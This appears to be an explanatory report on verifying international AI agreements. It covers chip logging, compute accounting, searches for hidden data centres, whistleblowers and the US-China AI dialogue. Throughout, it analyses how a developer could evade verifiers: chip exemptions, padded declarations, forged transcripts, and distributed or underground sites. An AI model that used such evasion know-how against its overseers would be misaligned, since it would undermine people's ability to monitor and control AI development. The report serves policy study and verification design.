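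Exemptions can invalidate the whole calculation. In the example with 100,000 chips, the hidden run needs only 3,820. If the owner may exempt 20,000 chips, the entire run can fit on those, and inspectors who check all of the other 80,000 will not find it.

Inspectors could try to classify the chips' work from outside, for example by measuring their power draw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this difficult if a state is trying to deceive them, and finds restricting the connections between chips more promising. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre, fast enough for text but too slow for the weight updates that large training runs exchange. The exempt chips could then run finished models or do small experiments, but could not efficiently join a large run. This would need only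 minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to be able to see the cables.

Inference is an easier case, because chips running a finished model also hold its weights in memory. The firmware could log these in the same way, which would be very useful for finding internal models. If the fourth model had been trained before the logging began, or on unregistered chips, the company might still expose it by letting staff use it on registered chips.

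### Whether the developer could forge a transcript

A log is useful only if the verifier can tell a true transcript from a false one. Under Shavit's formal standard, the test should accept nearly every true transcript, take few resources to run, and take more resources to fool than any developer has. No known test provably meets this standard, including the retraining tests of Choi and colleagues.

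Inspectors who sample weights from chips recover only a shard of the model, so a forger could invent the rest. Shavit argues, but does not prove, that this would probably be as hard as forging a complete transcript, because the invented parts would also need a believable training history that produced the right shard.

The verifier's one advantage is that the developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. The verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. North Korea likewise declared its plutonium in 1992 without knowing which tests inspectors would run.

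### Samples that the verifier chooses

The dispute over North Korea's reactor fuel shows why it matters who picks the sample. The IAEA wanted to choose the rods itself. Measurements of the rods that North Korea offered instead could have been accurate and still revealed little about the reactor's past. Similarly, a developer that picks which models or snapshots to hand over can ensure that the tests give accurate results but reveal nothing damaging.

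The closest nuclear equivalent to Shavit's proposal is environmental sampling, in which inspectors choose which surfaces to wipe. A chip's log could be more informative than a uranium particle, which may have arrived on second-hand equipment and does not show who enriched it or when. Each logged hash comes from one moment in one run, and the developer has to supply the corresponding weights and transcript. A resold chip could also carry hashes from its previous owner's work, but a directory with the date of each sale would show which owner produced them.

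The nuclear method is much harder to prevent, however, because uranium plants shed particles whether or not their operators want them to. A chip keeps a record of its past work only if its maker built in logging and its owner left it on. Most chips in use today would have no such record, so an inspector would find nothing on them even if free to choose which ones to examine.

Both methods also require the inspectors to reach the chips. To find a run on unregistered chips, the verifier would have to look for the buildings that house them.

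## A proposal to account for all computing power and search for hidden sites

Finding buildings that house unregistered chips is one part of a larger plan by Baker and colleagues. Every owner of a large stock of AI chips would declare, in confidence, which chips it has and what it has used them for. The verifier would then check whether the declared uses account for all the work the chips did, and whether the owner has undeclared chips.

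A list of models gives no total to check it against, but a stock of chips does, because the chips can do only so much work in a given time. For example, if a company's three declared models account for nearly all the work that its 100,000 chips could do in 90 days, the company cannot have trained a large fourth model on those chips in that time.

Baker and colleagues chose to account for computing power because AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings. Electricity, by contrast, has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space. The plan ignores small amounts of computing power. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a verifier tracking AI chips by the dozen would also have to track consumer electronics.

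### Four checks, and why the weakest decides the result

Baker and colleagues divide the work into four checks, one for each broad way of cheating:

- **Accuracy:** the company did the training it declared, in the way it declared.
- **Compliance:** the declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- **Known data centres:** the company did no large-scale work there that it left out of the declaration.
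- **Hidden data centres:** the company has no large stock of chips that it left out.

If all four claims are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. The two checks on data centres are about completeness.

Suppose the verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, a declared model that breaks the rules 90% of the time, undeclared work in a known data centre 80% of the time, and a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. A cheater who knows this will use a hidden data centre, so d, the chance of exposing the cheater, is 20% for the whole system. If the chance of a hidden model was 20% before the checks, a clean result lowers it only to about 17%. Catching undeclared work in known data centres 99% of the time would not lower it further, but catching hidden data centres 50% of the time would lower it to about 11%.

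This assumes that the cheater can take the safest option. A company without the money or the chips for a hidden data centre might have to take a bigger risk and cheat in a known one. A cheater could also do half the work in each place and stay under the limit in both. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the total amount the verifier wants to catch.

Some rules need fewer checks. If an agreement only limited how many chips a state could own, the verifier would need to search for hidden data centres but could ignore what the chips were doing. If the rule only required a company to run the model it had promised its customers, the accuracy check would be enough. But a ban on training a certain kind of model would require the verifier to look everywhere such a model could be trained.

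### Which layers help with completeness

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" to avoid relying on a single technology. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks. The table shows what they contribute to the two checks on data centres.

| Layer | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Hidden data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Chips refuse to run unapproved work |
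| Devices that record data passing between chips | Recorded data does not fit the declared work | Servers in sealed cases refuse to run unapproved work, or inspectors track chips from the factory |
| Power meters and other sensors | Declared work does not explain all the chips' activity | As for the recording devices |
| Whistleblowers | Engineers and data-centre staff come forward | Builders, suppliers and finance staff may also come forward |
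| Interviews | Staff contradict the declaration or each other | The same |
| National intelligence agencies | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | The same |

Recording devices and meters work only where somebody has installed them, so both layers need extra measures to deal with hidden sites. Chips locked to run only approved work would be useless to a cheater anywhere, but the verifier would first have to oversee the factories that make them and find the older chips without the lock. Replacing older chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

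The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, because they need no new hardware. Their effectiveness is also the hardest to estimate.

### How compute accounting works

For known data centres, the simplest version of compute accounting uses the formula

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

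Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 2.16 × 10^8 chip-hours, and declares 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training. Each chip has a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, roughly that of an H100. At 40% utilization, a chip does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the declared training accounts for about 1.74 × 10^8 chip-hours, or 80% of the total. The chips could have done another 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the remaining 20%, six times the EU's threshold for reporting a model.

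The answer depends heavily on the assumed utilization:

| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours accounted for | Work possible in the remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | All | None |
| 40% | 80% | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 64% | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The same declaration could therefore come from an honest developer with inefficient software or from a dishonest one with efficient software and a hidden model above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

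Across these 100,000 chips, each percentage point of utilization represents about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP over the 90 days. To notice a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would need to know the developer's utilization to within about 1.3 points. That is very demanding, since Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day alone, or 0.4 to 0.8 points at 40% utilization. With a million chips, the same 1.3 points would equal a run of 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that methods like this suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

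### Estimating utilization

Utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the chips and the software. Developers commonly reach about 50% for training. A verifier could narrow the range by looking at similar runs on similar chips, or by modelling how fast the declared work should run.

Baker and colleagues would assume a high figure for developers' efficiency. Otherwise a developer who found a faster method could finish its declared work early and secretly use the time saved. But a high assumption makes less efficient developers look as if they are hiding work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a developer improve its software. Between rival states, this would mean handing over technology, although they note that the developer could pay for it.

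The verifier could also estimate the number of operations the chips performed from their electricity use and compare it with the declared number. But developers often repeat some calculations during training because storing the results would be slower. These repeated operations use power but do not count towards the declared total, so the verifier would have to limit how many it accepts as an explanation for a gap between the two numbers.

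A more detailed method compares the pattern of power use over time. The verifier would run part of the declared work on similar chips that it controls and check whether the developer's meters show the same rises and falls. Baker and colleagues do not yet know how easily a cheater could imitate the right pattern, and they list the question as needing research.

### What the declaration has to include

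A developer that declared only its finished models would leave much of its computing unexplained. Staff also try ideas on smaller models, abandon runs that go badly, and train exploratory versions that they never intend to release. Anthropic says it routinely trains such exploratory versions. If all this work took a third of a developer's chip-hours, a third of its computing would be unaccounted for even though the developer had hidden nothing. The declaration therefore has to include failed and exploratory runs. This would also give the verifier a much fuller list of internal models than any current law requires.

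The chips also run finished models. To check this work, the verifier would need a sample of users' questions and the model's answers, and would repeat some of the calculations. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text would add only about 0.01% to the cost of producing it. But some of the text is highly sensitive, and some customers have arrangements that stop the AI company from keeping any of their data. Large customers could keep their own records and produce them when asked, while small ones could be exempt.

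AI chips can also do scientific work unrelated to AI. The owner could move this work to other kinds of chip or agree on a special way of checking it. The amount of computing declared for it should also be plausible. Baker and colleagues say it would be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

A cheater could also pad the declaration. If the company with four models claimed that its third model took twice as much computing as it did, the invented half could hide the computing used to train the fourth. The transcript tests of Choi and colleagues help to rule out a large fourth run on the same chips if they confirm that the three declared runs took place and were as large as declared, and if those runs fill the available chip-hours.

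The account would still miss a small run, such as fine-tuning an existing model, because the computing power used would fall well within the margin of error.

### Looking for hidden data centres

A hidden stock of chips could be inside a data centre that the verifier already visits, just as Iraq did undeclared nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site that the IAEA was inspecting. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants during construction, partly to make sure they have no secret rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

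For separate sites, Baker and colleagues rely most on tracking chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, much as Shavit proposed. They think the verifier could also trace many of the chips already in circulation, but an unknown number, including smuggled ones, would remain untracked. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also rely on chip tracking in their proposal for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of AI training runs.

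Large data centres also need a lot of electricity. A developer that wanted to do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization would need about 32,000 H100s. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 45 megawatts. Sites of this size often have their own electrical substation, which satellite images can show. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same 90 days would need a tenth as much power, about 4.5 megawatts, and its site would be much harder to tell apart from ordinary industry. Water use is a less reliable sign because some data centres cool their chips without much of it.

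Satellite images, including infrared images that show heat, are good for choosing places to inspect. Baker and colleagues nevertheless treat them as a supplement, because a state could put a data centre underground or in a building that seems to have another purpose. A developer could also spread its training over many smaller sites, none of which would stand out. This is becoming more practical, and Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance*, to be safe, that developers will soon lose very little efficiency by doing it. If so, the verifier would have to oversee small data centres as well as large ones.

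However, each measure that makes a data centre harder to see from above increases the number of people who know about it. An unusual building needs specialist contractors, and many small sites need more staff than one large site.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice a secret project, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

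If n people know about a hidden model and each independently has a chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

d = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With 287 people and a 1% chance each, d is about 94%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. These figures treat each person's chance as independent. In practice a government would choose loyal staff and watch them, so the true figures could be much lower. Baker and colleagues also expect the numbers to fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

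The proposal deals in particular with the case where a government monitors its citizens' computers and phones. Relevant staff would regularly visit an office near their workplace that the verifier had secured, where they could read the parts of the declaration about their own work. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that informants did not stand out. If a company had four models but declared only three, an engineer who had worked on the fourth would know that the list was incomplete, even if nobody had described the project as secret.

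The company might send actors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the people it sends against published papers and social media, and test whether they have the knowledge their jobs require. It could also reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which awarded them about $600 million in 2023. Paying only for allegations the verifier can confirm would discourage people from inventing them.

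Interviews could expose someone who does not intend to report anything, because a group of people may struggle to tell the same false story. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but recommend against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

Intelligence agencies do not need the suspected state's cooperation. They can direct inspectors to suspicious sites, as they did in Iraq and North Korea, and the IAEA has often learned of violations this way. But other countries cannot easily check an agency's evidence.

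Interviews, informants and spies might all fail against the same small, loyal team. If each method had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden data centre and the three were independent, using all of them would give an 87.5% chance. But if a team that could keep quiet in interviews could also avoid informants and spies, using all three would hardly improve on using one.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

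Most of these methods produce evidence that has more than one explanation. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies are hiding a model, and that 90% of those companies and half of the honest ones have an unexplained gap in their chip-hours. Then 180 companies hiding a model and 400 honest companies will have a gap. A gap therefore raises the chance that a company is hiding a model from 20% to about 31%, which is a good reason to ask questions but weak grounds for sanctions.

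Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation. The parties could set up a permanent commission of experts for this purpose, as some arms control agreements have done. If the developer says a failed run used the missing time, it can produce the run's transcript. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier could inspect more chips and interview more staff in the area under suspicion. The IAEA sometimes responds to a discrepancy by having a plant's entire stock measured again. This is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep their accounts in order.

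After that, the verifier could ask for access that the agreement does not normally allow. Tests that usually return only a yes or no could return more detail, and as a last resort inspectors could read the developer's code. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the developer turn off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This would stop an undeclared run in a known data centre but not in a hidden one, and it would come at great cost to an innocent developer.

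The other parties could also impose a partial penalty. Otherwise a state might commit a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to punish, that together amounted to a large one.

A state could also refuse such requests, as North Korea did. An agreement on AI could make refusal a violation, but the other parties would still have to decide what to do about it. They might also have much less time than in a nuclear case. A quarterly account would reveal missing chip-hours only after a 90-day run had ended, by which time the developer could have copied the model elsewhere. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detection at this stage gives the other side information but no warning. More frequent accounts would help, but the cost would rise roughly in proportion to their number.

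### Whether states would accept the checks

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They take into account rapid improvements in training methods and secret work with AI by military and intelligence agencies. In one version, states would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a jointly checked data centre to analyse the results without exposing secrets.

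The approach would work best in data centres where states had agreed to install the devices. A hidden data centre would have none, so success at the agreed sites would not automatically improve the weakest check. Harack and colleagues agree with Baker and colleagues, but this adds little independent support because Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports.

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, doubts that better technology would necessarily make an agreement easier. In 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Inspectors could help distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

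According to Daley, AI could produce a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts what the verifier can see. This leaves more doubt about whether the state is complying, which opponents of the agreement in the other country use to demand more access. That demand increases the fear of spying. Better tools for analysing data can make this worse, since a tool that finds a forbidden run can also extract secrets from the same records.

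The power readings in a compute account might show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, how reliable its chips are, or which data centres do military work. A rival could combine these readings with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it had a better AI system to analyse them.

Baker and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They propose analysing sensitive data on computers that both sides have secured and releasing only a small result, such as whether the declaration passed. Daley supports limits of this kind but considers it unproven that they would work against a state. Such limits also cannot control what an intelligence agency works out from other sources.

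History partly supports both sides. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. But missiles in fixed silos are easy to identify and have no civilian use, while a laboratory that makes vaccines could also make biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two because they are large and visible, but the same chips may serve a company's customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

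Verifying completeness makes the conflict harder to avoid. A verifier needs the records of a declared training run to check it, but needs some account of everything that happened in a data centre, including secret work that the agreement permits, to show that nothing else was done there. Searching for hidden sites means asking to enter buildings that the state says have nothing to do with AI. Harack and colleagues may be right that the equipment is achievable in five years, but governments would still have to accept it in the places where a cheater would most want to keep it out.

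Daley's article proposes measuring exactly what each method reveals, testing methods jointly before negotiations begin, and requiring anyone who demands more access to justify the demand with tested evidence. Daley does not claim that these steps break the circle, but they could at least make it harder to reject an agreement over an evasion that nobody has shown to be practical.

### Work between the United States and China

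In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, though American officials had earlier announced plans for an emergency line. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders endorsed such a channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

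On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. An emergency channel would let one government warn the other about a serious incident, but only if it chose to. Such a channel would be closer to the incident reports that companies already file than to an inspection.

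After a further meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would be very difficult to verify. Harack and colleagues class rules on AI-enabled weapons among the hardest to verify, and expect verification to remain limited even after five years' work. The methods of Baker and colleagues would be better suited to rules on data centres, where Harack and colleagues expect much more progress.

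Researchers are further along than governments. On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses verification through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure, and concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. It also considers how the US and China could develop methods that both would trust. Scientists developed such methods for nuclear tests, and negotiators later used their work in the 1996 test ban treaty, but Daley notes that the scientists' work took two decades.

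Some companies have started building equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which records the data passing through a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the calculations. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Baker and colleagues had said the field lacked adversarial tests of this kind. Amodo also reports that in July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development, though Amodo makes such tools and has an interest in promoting them. So far, both pilots cover chips that their owners have opened to the testers, so they test the check on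 known data centres but not the search for hidden ones.
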